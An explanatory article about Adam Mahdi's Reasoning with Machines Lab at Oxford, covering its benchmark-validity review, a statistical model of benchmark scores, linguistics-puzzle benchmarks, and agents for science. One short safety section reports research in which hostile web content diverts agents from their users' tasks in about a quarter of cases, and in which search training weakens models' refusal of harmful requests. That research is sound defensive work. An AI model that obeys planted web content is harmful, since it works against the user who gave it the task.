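# Adam Mahdi's Reasoning with Machines Lab at Oxford and its research on evaluating language models

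## The lab, its aims and its people

The Reasoning with Machines Lab at the University of Oxford studies how to evaluate large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Adam Mahdi, an associate professor, leads the lab, which is part of the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the internet and its effects on society. The institute's doctoral students do much of the lab's work. Most of the research is on whether the standard tests of LLMs measure what the tests' makers say they measure, and on how well the models perform when ordinary people use them.

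Mahdi came to language models from mathematics and biomedical engineering. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Adam Mahdi* lists earlier posts as a research assistant professor at North Carolina State University, a visiting fellow at the Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cambridge, and a research fellow at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering. He joined the Internet Institute as a departmental research lecturer in October 2021 and became an associate professor in April 2022. He was also its director of graduate studies from November 2022 to January 2025. According to an earlier version of the profile, he focused on digital health and led the publicly funded OxCOVID19 project. His interest in health continues in one of the lab's main studies, a trial of chatbots as medical advisers.

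### What a benchmark is, and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed task and scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the lab's review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability or property researchers want to measure), a task meant to call on it, and a metric that turns the model's answers into a score.

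Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left after a teacher buys four boxes of twelve and hands out thirty. A model that answers 18 gets full credit even if it memorized the answer, while a model that reasons correctly but makes a mistake in the final subtraction gets none.

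Reasoning can't be measured directly, as a person's height can, so a benchmark score stands in for it. The comparison with height comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the lab's statistical study of benchmark scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for tests of things like personality, which they couldn't measure directly either. A model that does well on a reasoning benchmark with high construct validity can in some sense reason, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

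Bean and colleagues call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score cannot separate those skills from reasoning. This becomes a bigger problem when people take success on school maths problems as evidence that a model reasons logically, which is a much larger claim.

The model that has memorized the answer illustrates contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. This can happen without bad faith, since developers train on web data and public benchmarks end up in it. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on them, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They also describe a slower version of the problem, in which a field that spends years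 trying to raise one score tends to keep the techniques that suit that test, even if no model was trained on the questions.

A test can avoid all of this and still be a poor guide to practice, because people use models in settings that differ from an exam. Psychologists call a test's relevance to real-world settings its ecological validity. When the University of Oxford (2026) announced the results of the medical trial, Mahdi called the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance a "wake-up call" for developers and regulators, and said the trial showed why the lab's work on construct validity matters.

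### How the aims have widened

According to its Oxford Internet Institute group page, the Reasoning with Machines AI Lab centres its research on benchmarking. It studies how to assess what AI systems can do, how they interact with people, and how to interpret their internal workings. For the last two, it combines human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, with mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. The page also lists "dynamic" evaluation as a research area, on the grounds that fixed benchmarks quickly become obsolete as models improve.

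The Reasoning with Machines Lab's *Research* page has a separate heading for AI safety, which covers constitutional AI (a method of training a model against a written set of principles) and reducing toxic output. Mahdi's current profile also lists evaluation, safety and human–LLM interaction, but has "agentic AI for science" in place of the research page's interpretability. Agents here are LLMs that work through many steps and use tools such as a search engine or a web browser. On its card at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, the lab says it wants such agents for literature discovery, evidence synthesis, hypothesis generation and decision support. The card also includes governance research under safety.

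These statements are undated, so their order is partly inferred. The order fits the publications, since the lab's two main papers on agents doing this kind of work date from March 2026. Interpretability is no longer one of the listed headings, but the lab still uses it as a method, mostly in the safety papers.

### The people

Andrew Bean led both the benchmark review and the medical trial. He studied applied mathematics at Yale and spent four years at the investment firm Bridgewater before moving to social data science at Oxford. His master's thesis there, according to his *cv*, was about teaching AI to cooperate with human partners. The Oxford Internet Institute lists his research subject as cooperation between people and AI, which helps explain why he ran a trial with the public as well as studying benchmarks. He was still a doctoral student when the university announced the trial in February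 2026. His advisers are Mahdi and Luc Rocher, another associate professor at the institute and the lab's closest regular collaborator. The institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* names Mahdi and Rocher as the review's senior authors.

Ryan Othniel Kearns, the review's second author, leads the work on a statistical model of benchmark scores. In April 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute described Kearns as a DPhil student in the lab who studies how metrology, the science of measurement, applies to the most advanced AI systems. Kearns had already written a master's thesis on construct validity in LLM evaluations.

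Three people with different research interests carry out the work on linguistics puzzles. Jude Khouja is the first author of LingOly-TOO, a benchmark that, according to the outside paper *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), alters the surface form of puzzles to control for memorisation. Khouja began a doctorate in September 2023 and is mainly interested in social cognition in machines, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Jude Khouja*. Lingyi Yang is not a member of the Oxford Internet Institute; the page *Lingyi Yang* from the University of Oxford's Mathematical Institute lists a postdoctoral post in the mathematics of data science. Karolina Korgul began a DPhil in October 2024 and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Karolina Korgul*, studies manipulation, deception and strategic behaviour in AI systems.

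Harry Mayne leads the research on self-explanations, which examines whether an LLM can give a reliable account of its own decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Harry Mayne* lists his supervisors as Mahdi and Jakob Foerster of Oxford's engineering department. Gould, a co-author, reports that the machine-learning conference ICML accepted another paper on the subject in May 2026. Mayne is also an AI consultant to the Zambia Evidence Lab, where he improves survey data and looks for ways to raise tax revenue, according to the International Growth Centre's page *Harry Mayne*.

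Yushi Yang, a DPhil student who also interned at Meta's AI laboratory in 2026, did much of the safety research. Yang's publication list shows that the group's students co-author each other's papers, with Mahdi usually listed last or close to it. Andrew Lee of Harvard shares senior authorship with Mahdi on two of the safety papers, and Filip Sondej of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków is another repeat co-author. According to the lab's *Contact* page, new students join through the institute's master's and doctoral programmes in social data science.

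### Research on safety

The safety papers are about how training changes a model's behaviour and how robust those changes are. The earliest concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the one people prefer. DPO makes models less toxic, and an earlier explanation was that it dampens a small number of "toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation on four open models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity*. They took each model before DPO and set only the suspect neurons to their post-DPO values, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons cut it only to 0.488. The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across the whole network, about half of which push towards toxicity and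 partly cancel the other half.

A later paper, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025), examines what happens when developers teach a safety-trained model a new skill. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models to use a search engine, rewarding them for correct answers to harmless questions. The models refused plain harmful requests about as often as before, but under adversarial testing they did much worse than models without the search training, and the safety score of their search queries fell by almost 70% in the worst case. The researchers traced this to a gradual drift in the models' internal states during training, and penalizing that drift restored the earlier level of safety without reducing accuracy. They tested only open models of at most 32 billion parameters, without the extra safeguards that a commercial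 product may have around its model.

Agents that browse the web face hostile content written by other people. Korgul, Yushi Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents*, to measure how often such content diverts an agent from its user's task. Across six models, agents were diverted in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so the difference between them is probably more informative now than the average.

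Sondej, Yushi Yang and Mahdi have also worked on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or tendencies from a trained model. A little retraining usually brings the unwanted material back. Their method, *RepSelect* (2026), restricts which parts of the network change. After deliberate attempts to restore the material, the probability of the unwanted answer had still dropped 4 to 40 times further than with the best competing method, while accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within 1–2% of the original. Some of the absolute reductions are smaller than these ratios might suggest. On one dataset the probability fell by 13% per token (a word or piece of a word), which compounds over a 50-token answer to leave only about 0.1% of the original probability.

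### Agents for science

The lab's main paper in this area tests whether LLMs can carry out a systematic review, in which researchers screen thousands of articles on a question and extract the relevant data from those that qualify. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduces AgentSLR, a workflow and a dataset of 16,248 article records for reviews of dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Lassa. The team ran five models on the stages of a review and compared their output with labels from epidemiologists who had done the same reviews by hand.

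Scores are in F1, a number from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false items. The best model reached 0.87 when deciding from the full text whether an article belonged in the review. Extracting the data was harder, partly because one article may report the same quantity several times, for different age groups or places, and each number is useless without the right context. No model averaged above 0.67 on this task. No model led at every stage, and costs differed by a factor of up to 96. The workflow could use only openly available articles, so the records cover only 27% of the epidemiologists' collection. A check on 1,004 closed-access articles gave broadly similar results.

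The researchers conclude that the models they tested, GPT-5.2 among them, were not yet reliable enough to do this work unsupervised. That conclusion is slightly at odds with the lab's Hugging Face card, which describes its agents as "reliable, transparent, and grounded in domain expertise". Stronger models have come out since, and the extraction scores are most worth remeasuring.

The other project on the Reasoning with Machines Lab's code page is MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026) compares agents with human searchers on it. The best agents matched the humans in accuracy but succeeded on largely different questions. They made up for weak planning with brute-force search, often continuing long after their searches had stopped being productive. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown these differences.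 Mayne's profile mentions forthcoming work on whether LLM-based agents can conduct academic research on their own.

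## A review of 445 benchmarks and a statistical model of their scores

In *Measuring what Matters*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Bean and colleagues examined 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks and recorded how each benchmark's makers tried to measure what they intended to. They started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They then searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers.

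Many of those papers only reported scores on existing benchmarks. The team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove papers that did not introduce a benchmark, that needed audio or video, or that were mainly about something else. That left 522 papers, which 29 experts cut by hand to 445. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept. Nine papers are too few to estimate how often it wrongly removed papers, but if it missed one in nine overall, the review is missing dozens of benchmarks.

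The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims its authors made.

### What the reviewers found

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. The raw counts in the appendix (225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones) give about 53% instead, so the share is best reported as about half.

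Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used a complete real-world task, such as writing a database query from a request in ordinary English. Invented tasks were much more common, appearing in 40.7% of benchmarks. Many benchmarks also chose questions for convenience, with 12.3% drawing only on datasets that were easy to get and another 27.0% doing so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it would do with larger numbers.

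In their results, Bean and colleagues report that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks and that 38.2% used human exams and other existing sources. In their recommendations, they give 38.2% as the share that reused either earlier benchmarks or exams. If the results are correct, this last figure is too low, because the combined share must be at least 42.6%.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This is probably the review's most quoted number, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in LLM evaluation, rightly cautions against reading too much into it. Many comparisons lack the analysis that a strong claim needs, but that doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. A thirty-point gap on a large test is unlikely to be luck, even without an error bar.

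Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks.

The broad picture of loose definitions and artificial tasks probably holds, but these percentages are not precise. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues call this moderate, but agreement was much lower on some of the main questions. The two reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match half the time, so the score is only 0.073. The score was 0.146 for how closely a task resembled real use, and 0.305 for whether the authors had assessed their own benchmark's validity. Judgements of realism also depended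 on how the question was worded. On a separate question, reviewers classed 119 benchmarks as "itself realistic", far more than the tenth or less with complete real-world tasks.

The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also ends in 2024, so it excludes Humanity's Last Exam, a widely reported test from 2025, and can't show whether practice has improved since.

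### The checklist, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They tried these out on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, partly because its makers had already followed much of the advice.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Named informal reasoning as the target and kept to basic arithmetic | Assess how much each problem depends on reading and how much on logic |
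| Measure only the phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator | Let every model answer with an expression, and have the scoring program work it out |
| Build a representative dataset | Gave question writers varied starting prompts and had people check the results | Reword questions, since small changes can trip LLMs up |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote the questions from scratch | Nothing |
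| Prepare for contamination | Published without the safeguards in the next column | Include a canary string (a unique marker that helps developers spot the test in training data) and keep some questions secret |
| Use statistics to compare models | Wrote a large, varied set and reported the spread over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | No error analysis | Sort the mistakes into types, as later researchers did |
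| Justify construct validity | Explained how the set improves on earlier ones in quality and scale | Discuss how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a standard layout for data, which makes the second recommendation harder to follow. A model that solves the problem but gets the layout wrong looks as if it can't reason. The suggested remedy is to test formatting separately and allow retries.

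GSM8K does quite well on the checklist but probably still suffered contamination, which Bean and colleagues think was partly avoidable. They mention generating new questions by rule as one remedy, as the lab's own LingOly-TOO does. But a checklist that designers complete before publication can't guarantee that a score will mean the same thing three years later.

They don't expect any benchmark to meet every item. They propose that authors publish the completed list as an appendix and explain what they skipped, so that users can judge whether the benchmark suits their purpose. This seems sensible and takes little effort. The review doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow the advice better predict what models can do, so the case for the checklist rests on general scientific practice and the experience of fields like psychology.

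### The argument in public

Mahdi, Bean, Kearns and Franziska Sofia Hafner, another doctoral student at the institute, made the case to a wider audience in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. They begin with the puzzle games on LinkedIn, which tell fast players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. They argue that nobody should believe this because of a sudoku result, and that AI researchers make a similar leap when they treat a benchmark score as proof of an ability.

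They are optimistic about fixing it. They say evaluators used to measure well-defined things, such as accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, but within a decade had to measure "reasoning" and "harmlessness", and their methods have not yet caught up. They want conference reviewers to ask for uncertainty estimates with every new benchmark, which would be an easy rule to enforce.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release connects the review to regulation, since the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as a way of assessing risk. It also gives an example of an unsupported claim. People may credit a model with a doctor's expertise because it passes multiple-choice medical exams, but those exams cover only a small part of what doctors do.

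The Transformer article and the press release are both less precise than the review. Bean and colleagues write in Transformer that about half of papers gave no clear definition, and the press release says much the same, but the review found that 78.2% gave one. The "half" seems to come from counting contested definitions as unclear. The Transformer article also contrasts rising scores with much weaker results in real applications. That may well have been true of the models they had in mind, but the review isn't evidence for it, because the reviewers studied how people build benchmarks and did not measure performance in use. The lab's direct evidence on that point comes from its medical trial.

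### Abilities behind the scores

One item on the checklist is to compare a benchmark with others meant to measure the same thing. If two tests both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that scores on the two maths tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of, say, geography. To check both, researchers need scores from many models on many tests, and a way to separate abilities from scores. Kearns proposed such a method in a master's thesis supervised by Mahdi, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

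The standard tool in psychology is the latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved abilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one LLM's scores and f is a shorter list of its abilities. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test, such as the effect of confusing instructions. If two maths benchmarks had high loadings on the same ability and a geography benchmark had a low one, that would be evidence that the maths benchmarks measure something specific.

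Unlike people, LLMs have a known size (the number of adjustable parameters in the network), and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns suspected that if a factor model left out size, the effect of size would show up as an ability. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) had found that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark scores and named it "Artificial General Ability". Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, also reduce many scores to a few abilities, but they don't account for measurement error, so quirks of individual tests end up in the estimated abilities.

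The structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, up to measurement error:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

B′ contains the transformed scores of all the models, n contains their sizes, and w is the rate at which each ability grows with the logarithm of size. L and E are the loadings and errors, as before. The compact formula doesn't show the residual that Kearns describes in the text, which is the part of each model's abilities that size doesn't explain. Without this residual, two models of the same size would have identical abilities.

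The scores need transforming because they are bounded. On a test with five options, guessing gives 20% and the maximum is 100%, so accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. For a score s and a guessing rate c, the transformation takes the natural logarithm of (s − c)/(1 − s), then adjusts for the task's difficulty and for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On the five-option test, a score of 60% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so the logarithm is 0. At 90% it is about 1.9.

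Kearns fitted the model to 4,395 LLMs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for openly available models. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice problems, from evaluating logical formulas to spotting sarcasm. A standard statistical procedure suggested five factors.

In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance among the subtasks. It tracked model size, which explained about 47% of its variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first has its highest loadings on simple counting and parsing, and the second on tasks that require a sense of meaning, such as those involving sarcasm and everyday causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and is associated with tracking several steps, such as following objects as people swap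 them.

Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a dominant factor, but the thesis's own results make this doubtful. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no information about size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same split. So the split seems to come from the transformation. Size also doesn't fully explain why models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. After Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. A better measure than parameter count might remove more of the correlation, since the amount of training data and computation matter too.

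Adding size did improve both statistics that combine a model's fit to the data with a penalty for complexity, although the measures of fit alone got slightly worse.

In the second experiment, Kearns held out each subtask in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing one. On average, both the structured model (average squared error 1.156) and observational scaling laws (1.473) clearly beat a prediction from size alone (3.561). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but its advantage over observational scaling laws is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask, on working out when events happened. The thesis's claim that the structured model generalises better than observational scaling laws needs more data.

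Kearns acknowledges that all the questions are multiple choice, many are contrived, and none concerns safety. Kearns also calls the model the first to extract abilities that are both interpretable and generalisable. The thesis dates from 2025 and became public in 2026. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) appeared in between and fits a related model to data from the same leaderboard. That model lets the effect of scale differ between families of language models. In that paper too, separate skills describe the results better than one overall law, which is some independent support for looking beyond a single general ability.

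### Is a checklist enough?

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher in Munich, thinks researchers should do more before they write any questions. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he argues that an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to simple tasks. A nomological network is a testable map of those relations. The idea comes from Cronbach and Meehl, the psychologists who introduced construct validity.

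Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. Researchers first draw the network, which might link reasoning to working memory but not to emotional intelligence. They then build a benchmark for each simple task, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism, and combine the results into a score for reasoning. Next they check whether scores across many models show the expected correlations. If a model does very well on reasoning but very badly on working memory, something is wrong with either the tests or the theory, and the last step is to work out which.

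Freiesleben cites the lab's review as evidence that many benchmarks also measure abilities they shouldn't, and would agree with its advice to define a phenomenon and test its parts separately. Freiesleben and the lab disagree about how much one benchmark can establish. The lab's checklist includes comparison with other tests as one item under the last of eight headings. Freiesleben argues that the word "reasoning" gets its meaning from the relations between tests, so even a precise definition isn't enough on its own. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), another framework for AI evaluation, covers both concerns. It turns the kinds of validity into questions, such as whether success on Mathematical Olympiad problems also predicts success on tests of common-sense reasoning.

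Kearns's model looks like a tool for Freiesleben's third step, but the two disagree about where the map should come from. Freiesleben would start from the leading theory of human cognitive abilities, partly because people will interpret "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. Kearns thinks importing such a theory distorts it, and prefers to build the map from the scores. Ilić and Gignac provide a little evidence for Kearns's view. They tried to sort leaderboard tasks into the abilities of that same human theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben would presumably suspect the benchmarks first, since their design is still immature. That's reasonable for now, but the theory will be hard to refute if researchers blame the benchmarks for every poor fit.

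The most direct evidence comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly. They dropped eight because the scores were too close together or distorted by formatting problems. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed across the two groups about as well as they did within each group, so the two groups don't seem to measure different things. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that aren't necessarily correlated.

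Answer format also mattered, often more than the concept. Desai and colleagues found that shared format had about twice the weight of shared concept in predicting how closely two benchmarks agreed (0.275 against 0.138). This supports the lab's advice to measure only the phenomenon and to check the effects of format. The weak agreement among safety tests supports its advice on definitions.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is a harder case for the checklist. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In the data of Desai and colleagues, model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. They report that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias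 that companies publish with a new model. Designers could define bias carefully, write sensible questions, justify their choices and still end up with a test like this. The lab's checklist does include the question of whether a model's failures go together with some other ability, but answering it takes scores from many models on many other tests. Desai and colleagues have released such scores so that the makers of a new benchmark can run the comparison with little work.

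Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge tests look alike even if they measure different things. They suggest subtracting the main shared component from every benchmark before comparing them. A structured model of the kind Kearns proposes would be another way to remove the effect. The dataset from Desai and colleagues mixes formats and includes 39 safety benchmarks, so it would be a much broader test of that model than 19 multiple-choice subtasks.

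## Controlled tests of models alone: linguistics puzzles and self-explanations

GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so asking it to work out Welsh grammar from a few translated sentences isn't a good test of its reasoning. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) respelled linguistics puzzles to try to stop models from recognising the languages. This method, which they call obfuscation, is meant to prevent models from relying on knowledge of the language or memory of the puzzle itself (contamination). The machine-learning conference ICLR published the work in 2026.

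The benchmark extends an earlier one, LingOly, which also used puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to Khouja and colleagues, LingOly showed signs of partial contamination even in languages with little text online, so choosing obscure languages wasn't enough to prevent it.

### How the puzzles are made

The team started with 82 Olympiad problems. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and students infer the rules and translate new ones, which requires no training in linguistics. The team removed clues such as the names of languages and regions. For each problem, they then wrote separate respelling rules specifying which letters could change places, and used them to generate up to six respelled versions. The originals and respelled versions together contain 6,995 sub-questions.

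Swapping letters at random would break many of the puzzles. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" changes with the last vowel of the word before it:

| Form | Used after | Example |
|---|---|---|
| -siz | e, i | *ev* (house) gives *evsiz* (homeless) |
| -suz | o, u | *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (unsalted) |
| -süz | ö, ü | *süt* (milk) gives *sütsüz* (without milk) |
| -sız | a, ı | *tat* (taste) gives *tatsız* (tasteless) |

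The two vowels in each pair take the same suffix because they are similar in tongue position and lip shape. If the respelling moves every pair down one row, e and i become o and u, o and u become ö and ü, and so on. *Evsiz* then becomes *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* becomes *tüzsüz*, ignoring changes to the consonants. Both words still follow the table, and a solver can find the rule in the same way as before.

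If the respelling swapped only i and u, the vowels that take -suz would be e and u, which have no such similarity. A solver would have to learn the suffix for each vowel separately, and couldn't work it out for a vowel missing from the examples. The rules therefore allow whole pairs to change places but not to be split.

The team also did not respell people's names or any borrowed words that help with the solution. For example, in a puzzle on Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and found that the same reasoning steps still solved them.

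### The scores

Each model gets two scores, M_og on the original problems and M_obf on the obfuscated ones. Both have the form

M = (1/82) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where nᵢ is the number of questions in problem i, and Mᵢⱼ is the share of sub-questions the model gets right in question j of that problem. For M_obf, that share is an average over the respelled versions. Every problem has equal weight, however many questions it contains.

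There is no partial credit, because a model can get most of the letters right by copying. One question asks for "your iguana" (with a plural "your") in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The problem gives *kahma* for "iguana", and the correct answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which looks close but has the wrong possessive in the wrong place.

The best scores were about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48 on the obfuscated ones. GPT-5 had the top obfuscated score, but it fell from 81% on the easiest level to 31% on the hardest. When each question is scored by its worst result across the different spellings, GPT-5's score falls to 0.29. Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is brittle. But some of this drop would occur even if the errors were random, because the worst of several attempts will be below their average.

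All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Does the gap measure knowledge?

Khouja and colleagues argue that the gap between the two scores comes from models using their knowledge of a language instead of reasoning. If so, the gap should be larger for languages that models know well, and it generally is. Obfuscation lowered scores by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the gap grew significantly with the number of speakers, the team's rough stand-in for the amount of training text. Somali, also in the benchmark, has about 24 million speakers, several times as many as Finnish, but probably much less text online. Still, a poor measure would usually hide a real relationship rather than create a false one, so this is fairly good evidence.

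The team also asked two models the questions without the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o scored 0.08 with the original spelling and 0.02 after obfuscation, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05 and 0.03. In one case, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples. Models can therefore answer some questions from knowledge alone. Knowledge could help a good deal more when the examples are present, but this test didn't measure that.

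Memory of the puzzles themselves can't explain the whole gap. The researchers got five problems from the 2025 Olympiad before they were published online and tested four models on them. All four did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, fell from 0.25 to 0.20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o from 0.16 to 0.09, and o3-mini from 0.10 to 0.08. Five problems is a small sample, however.

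A different explanation is that strange spelling makes a puzzle harder for anyone. To test this, the team gave each of 172 people one of six easy puzzles, half of them in the original spelling and half obfuscated. The participants, who spoke only English and had university degrees, averaged 21.7% on the original puzzles and 16.0% on the obfuscated ones, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. The evidence for the drop is borderline (p = 0.041 on one test and 0.059 on another), and only half of the participants did better than guessing.

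On the same six puzzles, models' average score falls from 45% to 37% in the paper's main text but from 28% to 15% in its appendix, perhaps because the averages cover different sets of models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost about as much as people did, according to the main text. So on these easy puzzles, unfamiliar spelling might account for the whole drop in the better models' scores.

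Khouja and colleagues accept that prior exposure to a language isn't the only cause of the gap, but argue that the effect on people was small, so a model with robust reasoning shouldn't lose much either. They suggest that people may have tried less hard when the text looked strange, and participants with obfuscated puzzles spent somewhat less time on them. Knowing English may also have helped with some of the original puzzles. One included the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban".

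The reply is reasonable, and the Ligurian puzzle, one of the six, supports it. Ligurian is a Romance language of northern Italy, so models trained on Italian have an advantage. In the appendix figures, models' scores on this puzzle fell 28 points after obfuscation, while people's rose 2. But each group had only about 15 people, and on the puzzle in Kabyle, a language of Algeria, people's scores fell more than models' did.

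Obfuscation could also hurt models by disrupting tokenisation, the way they split text into chunks before processing it. The team tested this by putting dashes between characters to make one multilingual model, Aya 23, read the puzzles character by character. Its scores didn't improve, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the gap. The evidence is less clear than that, because most of the gap disappeared when the dashes were added. Obfuscation lowered the score from 0.087 to 0.050 with normal tokenisation, but only from 0.051 to 0.045 with dashes, though scores this low had little room to fall.

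*Load-Bearing Context*, an experiment from outside the lab, approaches the problem by removing one example from each of 53 puzzles from the same Olympiad. Where possible, the removed example contained a word needed for an answer. A puzzle on Pali lost its only example of *hoti*, meaning "is". Three leading models, told to abstain if they lacked information, rarely did so and often answered correctly. They may have known the language or inferred the missing word from related forms. Deleting examples from obfuscated puzzles would help distinguish between these explanations, because a model couldn't recall a word in a newly invented spelling.

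Knowledge probably explains much of the gap between the original and obfuscated scores in widely spoken languages, but the gap doesn't measure its effect precisely. The original score overestimates reasoning, and the obfuscated score may slightly underestimate it.

### A gold-medal score on unseen problems

Khouja and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning remained an open challenge for the best models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested newer models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, for which students usually qualify through national competitions like the British one. The problems were confidential until the contest, so no model could have trained on them. Members of the official jury graded five of the AI systems by the criteria used for students, without knowing which system had written each answer.

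Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold medal cutoff of 70.0, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Opus 4.8 also got 68.1% under automatic exact matching, so the result doesn't depend on generous marking.

Knowledge of the languages doesn't seem to explain it either. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background from the problems, Opus 4.8's automatic score fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the noise. Opus was worse than GPT 5.6 Sol at recognising words from these languages (52.5% against 75.0%), yet much better at the puzzles. The researchers kept the original spelling, so a model could still have recognised a language. But there is very little text in these languages online, and in LingOly-TOO the inflation was largest for languages with many speakers.

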